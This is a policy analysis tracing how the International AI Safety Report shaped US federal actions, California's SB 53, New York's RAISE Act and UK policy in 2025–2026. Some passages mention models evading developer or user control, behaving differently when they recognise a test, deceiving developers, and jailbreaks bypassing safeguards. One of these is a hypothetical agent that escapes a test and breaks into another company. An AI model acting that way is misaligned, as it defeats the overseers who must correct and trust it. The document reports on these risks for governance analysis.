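Vice-president J. D. Vance set out the new administration's view at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that safety rules tend to protect the large companies that ask for them, and that heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. But he also said that not all safety concerns should be dismissed, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He did not mention the Report, which had been published 13 days earlier. In effect, he accepted one part of its subject, the use of AI by hostile people and states, but said little about systems that fail or escape control on their own.

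The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement. It published no list of objections, so Vance's speech is the closest thing to an explanation. The statement does not mention the Report either, so declining to sign it was not a refusal of the Report.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement he said that officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI kept the institute's most important job, testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

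Lutnick asked CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This focus comes close to settling the evidence dilemma in favour of waiting. Criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks, and developers could test whether a model helped with making a weapon. The evidence for loss of control came from laboratory results at that time, and experts disagreed about the risk. CAISI therefore had a reason to leave the subject alone, although Lutnick did not say that the Report was wrong about it.

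The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The chapter on diplomacy says that international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD and the G7, had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It proposes arguing for the American approach inside such bodies, so official policy at that point was still to take part in them.

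### How the American name disappeared

On 4 July 2025, three weeks before the Action Plan, the UK government published a new list of panel members. Of the 33 seats, 27 have the same occupant as in the 2025 edition.

| Seat | 2025 edition | List of 4 July 2025 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Awaiting nomination | Listed |
| Kenya | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Listed |
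| OECD | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Listed |
| Philippines | Dominic Vincent Ligot | Awaiting nomination | Listed |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Listed |
| United States | Saif M. Khan | Abby Warren | Not listed |

The UK government's list describes Warren as a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, responsible for AI and technology. By July the Trump administration had been in office for more than five months and had taken the word "safety" out of its own institute's name, so Warren's presence is good evidence that it was still willing to take part. It is not known why the administration chose a lawyer or how much attention her superiors gave the Report.

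The opening pages of the 2026 edition give only the names of countries and organisations, 32 in total: 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio also counts 29 nations on his website. The edition's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that more than 30 countries still backed the Report.

The United States seems to have formally left the panel between 25 November 2025 and 3 February 2026, when the 2026 edition appeared. According to the UK government's first Key Update, the panel still had representatives from 30 countries in October 2025, and the November update repeats the figure. No other country left, so the 30 must include the United States. The figure may not show that an American was still active, since the UK also counted 30 nations in July, when two seats were empty.

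The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked it about the decision not to back the final version.

American researchers and companies continued to contribute to the Report after it lost the US government's name. Researchers from Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Stanford helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it, as they had the year before. OpenAI, which is not among the reviewers of the 2025 edition, also reviewed this one.

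### Explanations for the refusal

The administration has never explained its refusal, so any explanation has to rest on its other actions at the time. Officials may have objected to the Report's contents, or they may have been withdrawing from joint international projects in general, whatever they produced.

The 2026 edition should have been easier for this administration to accept than the 2025 edition. That makes an objection to the content a less convincing explanation for the refusal, even from a government that disliked the word "safety". In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity policies from its guidance on AI risk. The 2026 edition no longer had chapters on bias or the environment. Much of what remained concerned cyberattacks, weapons and system reliability, which CAISI was also working on.

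Jobs and loss of control are more likely sources of disagreement. But if the US government disliked particular passages, it could have recorded a dissent under the UK government's procedures, as Ireland's nominee did in 2024, and stayed on the list. Removing the name altogether fits better with not wanting to be associated with the report than with disputing a finding.

The timing suggests that the American name disappeared from the panel as part of a wider retreat from international commitments. At about the same time, in January 2026, the United States completed its exits from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 other international organisations and agreements. On 20 February, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance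 of AI." He had said much the same to the UN Security Council the previous September.

In the same week as that speech, however, the United States and 89 other countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The endorsement is compatible with the speech, because the declaration consists largely of voluntary initiatives and names no risks, but it shows that Washington was not refusing every international text on AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls that Kratsios also used the summit to offer other countries partnerships to help them achieve "strategic autonomy". Kerry, a Brookings scholar and former acting commerce secretary, also points to Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains that brought together 24 governments.

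The administration was building its own coalitions while leaving those led by others. At a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, quotes him as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He urged them to pursue partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework.

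It is hard to apply any of this to the Report, which recommends no policies. Kratsios's words cover it only if officials saw a shared account of the risks as a first step towards shared regulation. They may well have, since Vance had linked talk of safety with rules that favour large companies, but no official has confirmed it.

British sponsorship may also have counted against the Report. Its secretariat is based in the UK's AI Security Institute, and at some point the Trump administration asked American developers not to give that institute their models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reports that the administration had dropped the request by October 2026. This is evidence of friction with the institute that later eased, but access to unreleased models is a much more sensitive matter than a name on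 a list of advisers.

By November 2026, Trump had commissioned his own Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a report on AI risks, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. This suggests that the administration did not object to scientific advice on AI risk in itself. He commissioned the report after a summer of serious incidents, so the decision is weak evidence of what officials thought in February, but it is consistent with a government that wanted its own assessment. On the whole, reluctance to put the country's name to a multinational document about AI safety explains the refusal better than disagreement with the findings does.

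### What survived without the name

The Report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Federal policy since 2024 addresses some of these risks more than others, and none of the public policy texts cite the Report.

| Federal measure | Stated grounds | Overlap with the Report | Does it name the Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, August 2024 | Safety research and testing, following Biden's order | Testing models for dangerous capabilities | No, in NIST's announcement |
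| CAISI's mission, June 2025 | Innovation and national security | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | No |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | American leadership in AI and national security | Cyberattacks, weapons, deepfakes, reliability, jobs | No |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyber defence and protection of American technology | Cyberattacks | No |
| Hold on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | National security | Ways around safeguards | No sign of it; the order is secret |

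NIST presented the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as building on Biden's order and on promises that companies had made to the White House, rather than on the International AI Safety Report. No full edition of the report existed yet for them to cite, and the interim report was three months old.

The Action Plan has the widest overlap. In it, the White House warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and wants CAISI to evaluate models for these risks. It calls for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, standards to help courts deal with deepfakes, and research on how AI affects employment. It also says that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, and proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside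 a model) and AI control.

That programme is the closest the plan comes to the Report's chapter on loss of control, but the plan gives a different reason for it. The White House argues that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, not that people might permanently lose control of them. The same experiments could serve both purposes, so a researcher funded under the plan might well produce evidence for a later edition of the Report. A policymaker who read only the plan would not learn why some experts think the problem could be catastrophic.

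Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is much narrower. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to defend government networks against attack and to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also creates the category of "covered frontier model". Agencies were to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency could designate a model as covered. Developers could then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing or approval.

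The 2026 edition describes a method like the order's: testing for a dangerous capability, setting a threshold and taking extra precautions once a model crosses it. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out such thresholds for praise in his foreword. But companies were using them in their own safety policies before the first full edition appeared, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's Executive Order 14110. Biden's order is a likelier source than the Report, which the administration had refused to back four months before the new order.

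Biden's order named weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control, whereas Trump's sets its threshold by cyber capability alone. The word "safety" does not appear in Trump's order, and "risk" appears only in "insider-risk". The order refers instead to "new national security considerations". The Congressional Research Service calls this an apparent shift from AI safety, such as encoding human values in a system, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

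Federal policy still addresses control of AI in some areas. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires any AI that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These qualities are relevant to the Report's chapter on malfunctions. However, the memorandum does not extend the requirement to the models that the public uses from the same companies.

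The analysts also say the voluntary system would have gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days were too short to find problems. A longer period would not necessarily help with models that can recognise a test.

### The hold on Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the government went well beyond voluntary review. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was disabling two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the government had told it to suspend access for anyone who was not an American national. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and, the German broadcaster DW reported, Anthropic's foreign employees.

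The government did not publish the order. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, relies on Anthropic's account of it. Anthropic said that the order cited "national security authorities" and that officials were worried about jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The company considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

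According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law lets Commerce privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but an order covering all foreigners was unprecedented. They may have chosen this law simply because it was the quickest power available, so its use does not prove that anyone feared a biological or chemical weapon.

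*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. In late June, officials let a few American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June they lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively and address them, according to DW, which cites a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", which in export control means the risk that goods reach the wrong user.

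The concern about jailbreaks overlaps with a finding in both editions of the Report, that users can still get round the safeguards on leading models. But if such weaknesses are as widespread as the Report found, they were a reason to act against many models or to examine what made these two more dangerous. Officials never published that comparison. Just Security records speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Jailbreaks may therefore not have been the government's only reason for acting.

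Kerry describes policy in these weeks as lurching from opposing any regulation of AI, to voluntary review, to shutting down the most advanced models. He adds that officials first wanted 90 days for the review and negotiated down to 30. This sequence suggests that the Report did not guide policy, even indirectly. Its findings about cyberattacks had been available since February, and neither the order nor the hold followed from anything new in it. By then, the administration had particular models with advanced cyber capabilities to worry about.

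### CAISI stops publishing

The federal government published less of its own evidence on AI safety during 2026. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. ABC News reports that a new director lost the job within days of starting in April, and that the next resigned after a few months. The centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that political appointees would alter or mute the results, while others hoped that the arrangement would bring the centre more attention and money.

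When CAISI's results stay inside the government, outsiders cannot check whether those results match the Report's conclusions about cyberattacks and weapons. A lack of published federal findings after mid-2026 is therefore not evidence that officials found little to worry about.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the purpose as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anyone searching later federal documents for the Report's subject will need to search for "SI" too.

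By then, reports of AI agents evading their developers' control had forced the administration to address the subject. Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact but had not explained how officials would monitor it. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of other governments, even China's.

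### Congress

Congress had no part in the decision on the 2026 edition, and it has often disagreed with the White House about AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the administration favoured such a ban. Members who wanted a scientific basis for federal law could have used the Report whatever Commerce thought of it.

There is little sign that Congress or the agencies that support it have cited the Report. The Congressional Research Service's briefing on Executive Order 14409 discusses classified testing, gaps in voluntary review and the case for compulsory evaluations without naming the Report. The briefing is short and concerns a domestic order, so the omission means little by itself. No citation by name has been found in the work of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, or in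 committee hearings. The absence is weaker evidence for hearings, because witnesses submit long written statements and a citation in one could easily have gone unnoticed.

The briefing mentions two proposals on the same subject. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. Neither had become law as of the July briefing.

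Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in ways the developers did not intend.

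These three proposals do not appear to cite the Report either, but they overlap with it more than Trump's order does. Schiff's approval requirement resembles an arrangement discussed in the 2025 edition, in which developers must show evidence of safety before release. Evaluators working inside a company could observe a model in use as well as in formal tests, which would help with the Report's concern that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Liability for unintended actions would cover malfunctions, which the executive branch had mostly not addressed.

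Even so, the resemblance does not show that the sponsors drew on Bengio's work. In September 2023, two months before governments commissioned the Report, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licensing for advanced AI, overseen by an independent body. American bills often open with findings, where sponsors give the evidence for acting. A reference to the Report there would be the simplest proof that Congress had used a document the administration would not endorse.

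## California and New York: the Report in the making of state law

California legislators used the Report openly, while members of Congress have drafted AI bills that do not appear to cite it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of Senate Bill 53 for a hearing on 16 July 2025, quotes the Report on the first page. The bill became the first American law on the safety of frontier AI that September. Its findings credit a report that California's governor had commissioned and do not name the International AI Safety Report. Most of what the International AI Safety Report contributed to the bill came through the commissioned report.

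### A veto that asked for evidence

State Senator Scott Wiener had tried to regulate frontier AI a year earlier. His bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to hire outside auditors and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls the bill a stricter version of the law that California eventually adopted. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

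In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill singled out the largest models whatever people used them for, and that it lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. The interim report had been out since May, but the 2025 edition, the first full one, was still four months away. It therefore cannot have persuaded the two politicians who mattered most to SB 53 that the state should act before a disaster.

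Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley to lead a working group. Their brief echoed the veto. It called for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to a press release from Wiener's office on the California State Senate website.

Wiener waited for the working group's recommendations before adding reporting requirements to SB 53. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as it stood on 27 March 2025, when it protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, records some disappointment that the bill had no reporting or auditing requirements. The 2025 edition of the International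 AI Safety Report had been out for two months by then and had not led Wiener to add such requirements. The working group published its final report on 17 June. By 8 July the bill required safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports. According to a hearing transcript from CalMatters, a news organisation, Wiener told the Assembly committee that "we then incorporated aspects of that working report into SB 53".

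An earlier draft of the bill lacked the provisions, and its sponsor traced them to the California report. This is about the best evidence of influence that a legislative record can offer. The delay was probably also tactical, since Newsom would find it awkward to veto his own experts' advice.

### Eleven citations in the California report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) mentions the International AI Safety Report eleven times in the running text. Ten of those mentions use a version of the interim report's title, although they refer to the 2025 edition, so a search for the exact name would miss nearly all of them.

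| What the California report takes from the Report | Citations |
|---|---|
| A definition of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks) | 1 |
| Its standing as a summary of where experts agree and disagree | 2 |
| The evidence dilemma | 1 |
| What current models can do, and how quickly they may improve | 3 |
| Three groups of risk, and the strength of the evidence for each | 2 |
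| Uncertainty about how far developers' own use of AI will speed up their research | 1 |
| Progress from using more computing power when a model runs, not only in training | 1 |

All eleven are in the introduction and describe the state of AI or of the evidence about it. None is the source of a recommendation. The evidence dilemma comes closest, since Bommasani and colleagues write that gaps in the evidence led them to consider public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents. This is a sensible answer to the dilemma, because a disclosure rule is a fairly light burden if the risks turn out to be small and produces the missing evidence if they do not. But they cite two other papers for the idea of policies that generate evidence, and Bommasani wrote one of those with the working group's three leaders and others.

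The working group argues for disclosure mainly by citing history. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer, and energy companies publicly cast doubt on climate projections that their own researchers had made. The group took its newest evidence of danger from the AI companies. OpenAI, for example, had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report was published too early to include this.

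The two reports also share people. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers in California, had contributed to the 2025 edition, as had Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Percy Liang and Dawn Song. Bengio reviewed the California draft, as did two other contributors to the Report, Arvind Narayanan and Jessica Newman. The citations are therefore not an independent endorsement, and these people could have given California much the same advice without the Report. However, none of the working group's three leaders was an author of the Report, and one of them, Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. It matters that she and Bengio, who had supported the bill, could accept the same account of the science.

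### The committee's two analyses

In their July analysis, the Assembly committee's staff wrote that critics argue the evidence is still too limited to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. The staff answered by quoting the Report's passage on the evidence dilemma, including the half about measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. This is an incomplete rebuttal, because that half supports the critics' point. The staff give a better answer later in the analysis, where they explain that SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047 and prescribes no particular safety standards.

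They wrote that Newsom, in his veto, had stressed the importance of "addressing the evidence dilemma", although he does not use those words in the passages they quote. The phrase gave them a name for the disagreement and let them present SB 53 as the way to resolve it.

The staff had consulted the Report directly as well as the governor's summary. They cite the Report by page for the definition of AI agents, for cyberattacks and for early signs that models can evade oversight. But their description of its three risk groups follows the California report's paraphrase almost word for word, even though the footnote credits the Report.

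By the time of the second hearing, on 11 September, the quotation had moved. In the later analysis, also titled California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the opening summary no longer contains the critics' objection or the Report's reply. Both the quotation and the three risk groups survive in the background section on frontier models. There is no sign that anyone had challenged the passage. The new summary is largely a list of what Wiener had given up to meet opposition:

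- independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers
- whistleblower protection for contractors
- public disclosure of risks from models that developers use internally
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, now $1 million

The loss of the audits shows that even the California report had limited power, because its authors had called outside assessment of risk essential.

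Lobbyists on both sides cited the governor's report. Anthropic supported the bill as a way to put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which wanted further amendments, quoted the report's warning against defining coverage by a developer's size, since a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. Neither side mentions the International AI Safety Report in the letters as the committee printed them.

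### What the law says and requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act's text, held in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with sixteen findings. In them, the legislature credits the working group with "sound principles", cites the California report as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk, and repeats that report's principles nearly verbatim.

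The California law also contains wording from the Report, which reached it through two intermediate documents. The 2025 edition lists "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control over general-purpose AI" among possible future harms. The California report shortened this to "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", and Wiener quoted that version in his statement to the committee. The enacted finding refers to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the Report's three risk groups, and gives as examples "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The wording is distinctive, the dates fit and the intermediate documents cite their source, so this is much stronger evidence of influence than most unattributed overlap.

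Legislators weakened the finding before enacting it. The July draft said there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose such risks, while the enacted version says "there is concern". The September analysis does not mention the change, which removed the finding's only claim about the strength of the evidence.

The heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what they do when a model reaches one, how they use outside assessors, and how they manage the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

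All developers above the computing threshold, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the disclosure rules. The largest companies must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

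A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways.

| Danger named in SB 53 | Related risk in the Report | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Malicious use: biological and chemical attacks | Closely |
| A cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight | Malicious use: cyberattacks | Partly: the law leaves out attacks that people direct with AI's help |
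| A model evading the control of its developer or user | Malfunctions: loss of control | Closely, though the law does not require that control be hard to regain |

The gap on cyberattacks matters because the Report's best evidence concerns criminals and state-backed groups who use AI as a tool. The July draft had covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" an attack. The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. The July draft included loss of control that damaged property, but the final law requires death or bodily injury. If an AI agent escaped a test and broke into another company without hurting anyone, its developer would generally have to report the incident only if the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

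California's law covers harms for which the evidence was still partial, and leaves out scams, sexual deepfakes and bias, for which the Report found the firmest evidence. The state chose to act early but cautiously, since the law mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

### Reasons, language or authority

Little in these provisions depends on the Report. President Biden's 2023 executive order had already named much the same dangers and used the same computing threshold. Whistleblower protection and CalCompute came from SB 1047. The safety frameworks came from the companies, many of which had promised at the Seoul summit to publish them, and Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments into law. If that description is right, those promises did more to shape the law's main duty than the Report did, though both came from the same series of summits.

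Newsom and Wiener had agreed on the basic reason for acting in 2024, so the Report did not supply that either. It supplied some language, in one finding and in the committee's framing of the debate, but its largest contribution was probably authority. Newsom had asked for science, and the working group could meet much of that request by adopting an existing international assessment instead of conducting its own review. This saved time and may have prevented an argument about whose experts to believe. It is doubtful that SB 53 would have failed without the Report, since the committee had approved the July version by 10 votes to 0, which suggests that few members needed persuading.

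### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced on 5 March 2025, five weeks after the 2025 edition came out. But MultiState's *The RAISE Act* traces the bill's inspiration to SB 1047. The bill became law on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

The evidence of the Report's use in New York consists of press releases. One on the New York State Senate website, urging colleagues to finish the bill, says the Report "has warned" that near-future AI may bring large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control of AI. A second New York State Senate release uses the same quotation. Both keep the British spelling "labour", so whoever wrote them probably copied from the Report rather than from California's version. Neither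 passage mentions that experts disagree about these risks. The first release also quotes the California report's line that the chance to establish effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely", but attributes it only to "one recent report".

These citations name the Report, but they are weaker than California's. Supporters used the Report to promote a bill whose template predated the 2025 edition, and no equivalent of California's working group connected the Report's findings to particular provisions.

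Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, New York's goes further by creating an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, to enforce the law, issue rules and publish an annual report on AI safety. That office could come to use the Report regularly in its official work. California's law does not clearly give any agency such a role. Its closest equivalent is a yearly review by the Department of Technology, which must consider scientific literature when it advises on which models and developers the law should cover.

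### Whether federal law could undo this

A federal law could override both acts. The Senate dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws in the same month as the first Assembly hearing. In December 2025, days before New York's bill became law, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the risk to the acts comes from a court ruling or from Congress. Some draft federal bills, including one by Senator Marsha Blackburn, would override state laws on frontier AI, while the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts would leave stronger state laws in force.

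Bommasani and colleagues had described a precedent in which weaker federal rules pre-empted some states' firm responses to the harms of smoking. Wiener's law provides for a milder version of this. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict or substantially equivalent. The law also bars California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

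## The United Kingdom: the Report's sponsor, without a frontier AI law

California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI in 2025. The United Kingdom, which commissioned the Report, pays for much of it and houses its secretariat, still had no such law at the end of November 2026. Its ministers wrote forewords to both full editions and sent the first to Parliament. In a November 2023 statement, the government told MPs that everyone at the Bletchley summit agreed that future decisions on AI safety "must be underpinned by appropriate evidence". British policy since then is a good test of how a government uses evidence it has paid for when its priorities change.

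### Refusing to sign in Paris

Neither the UK nor the United States signed the Paris summit statement in February 2025. That July, Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, explained the British decision in a letter to Lord Effingham, whose question about it she had taken for the government in the House of Lords. She wrote that the UK agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. But the government felt that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

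The complaint about national security is fair. The signatories name only risks to information integrity, whereas the Report covered cyberattacks and biological weapons at length. The Report was an obvious source for Twycross to cite on the harder questions, but she did not mention it.

A year later, though, the UK endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which names no risks and is no clearer about global governance than the Paris statement. If weak language on security was reason enough to refuse in Paris, it should have been reason enough in New Delhi. The United States also refused in Paris and endorsed in New Delhi. British ministers may have wanted to avoid a public difference with the new administration in Washington, or they may have decided that the text demanded too little to be worth refusing. Twycross's letter predates New Delhi and does not mention the American position, so it does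 not show which explanation is right.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government narrowed the institute's remit to serious risks with security implications, giving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

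Bias is the only risk in the 2025 edition that the government explicitly ruled out. The government's examples also omitted privacy, copyright, the environment and jobs, which have little to do with security as ministers used the term.

The examples also left out loss of control, but AISI continued to address it. In December 2025 it warned that unintended behaviour by AI systems could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". A member of the House of Lords read the passage out in a debate the following month, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a website that follows Parliament. AISI's researchers also interpreted the remit broadly, measuring, for example, how persuasive chatbots can be on political issues and how many people in the UK turn to them for emotional support. The renaming seems to have changed little in the institute's work on the risks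 most specific to frontier AI.

The 2026 edition of the Report later dropped the chapters on bias and several other subjects outside AISI's new remit. The two changes may be connected, since AISI houses the secretariat, but there is no evidence that ministers asked Bengio to drop the chapters.

No single body took over the risks that AISI set aside. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them. The committee heard about AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It found that the government had taken important steps on national security but had otherwise concentrated on growth.

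### The promised bill

Labour won the general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Rough, 2026). The new government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. Rough writes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing published in October, that the government has introduced no legislation on the subject since.

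Ministers dropped their promise to legislate gradually, without announcing it. In July 2025 Twycross was still "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", although she added that any law had to fit a broader global approach. On 3 February 2026, the day the 2026 edition came out, the government told the Lords only that it would "legislate where necessary" and would do so carefully to avoid stifling innovation, according to Westminster Brief.

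In May an MP asked what the government was doing to ensure that companies developed AI responsibly. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, pointed to AISI, to a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and to "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Such regulation is nearly the opposite of what the manifesto promised, because it applies to the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI rather than to the few companies that build the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the policy to 2022, when the Conservative government told existing regulators to take a light-touch approach.

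Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, moved AISI into a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table as minister for AI. Narayan's language hardened a little. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech at Imperial College London in October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." But he also argued that laws are not enough, citing the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little, he said, because the state had no means of enforcing them.

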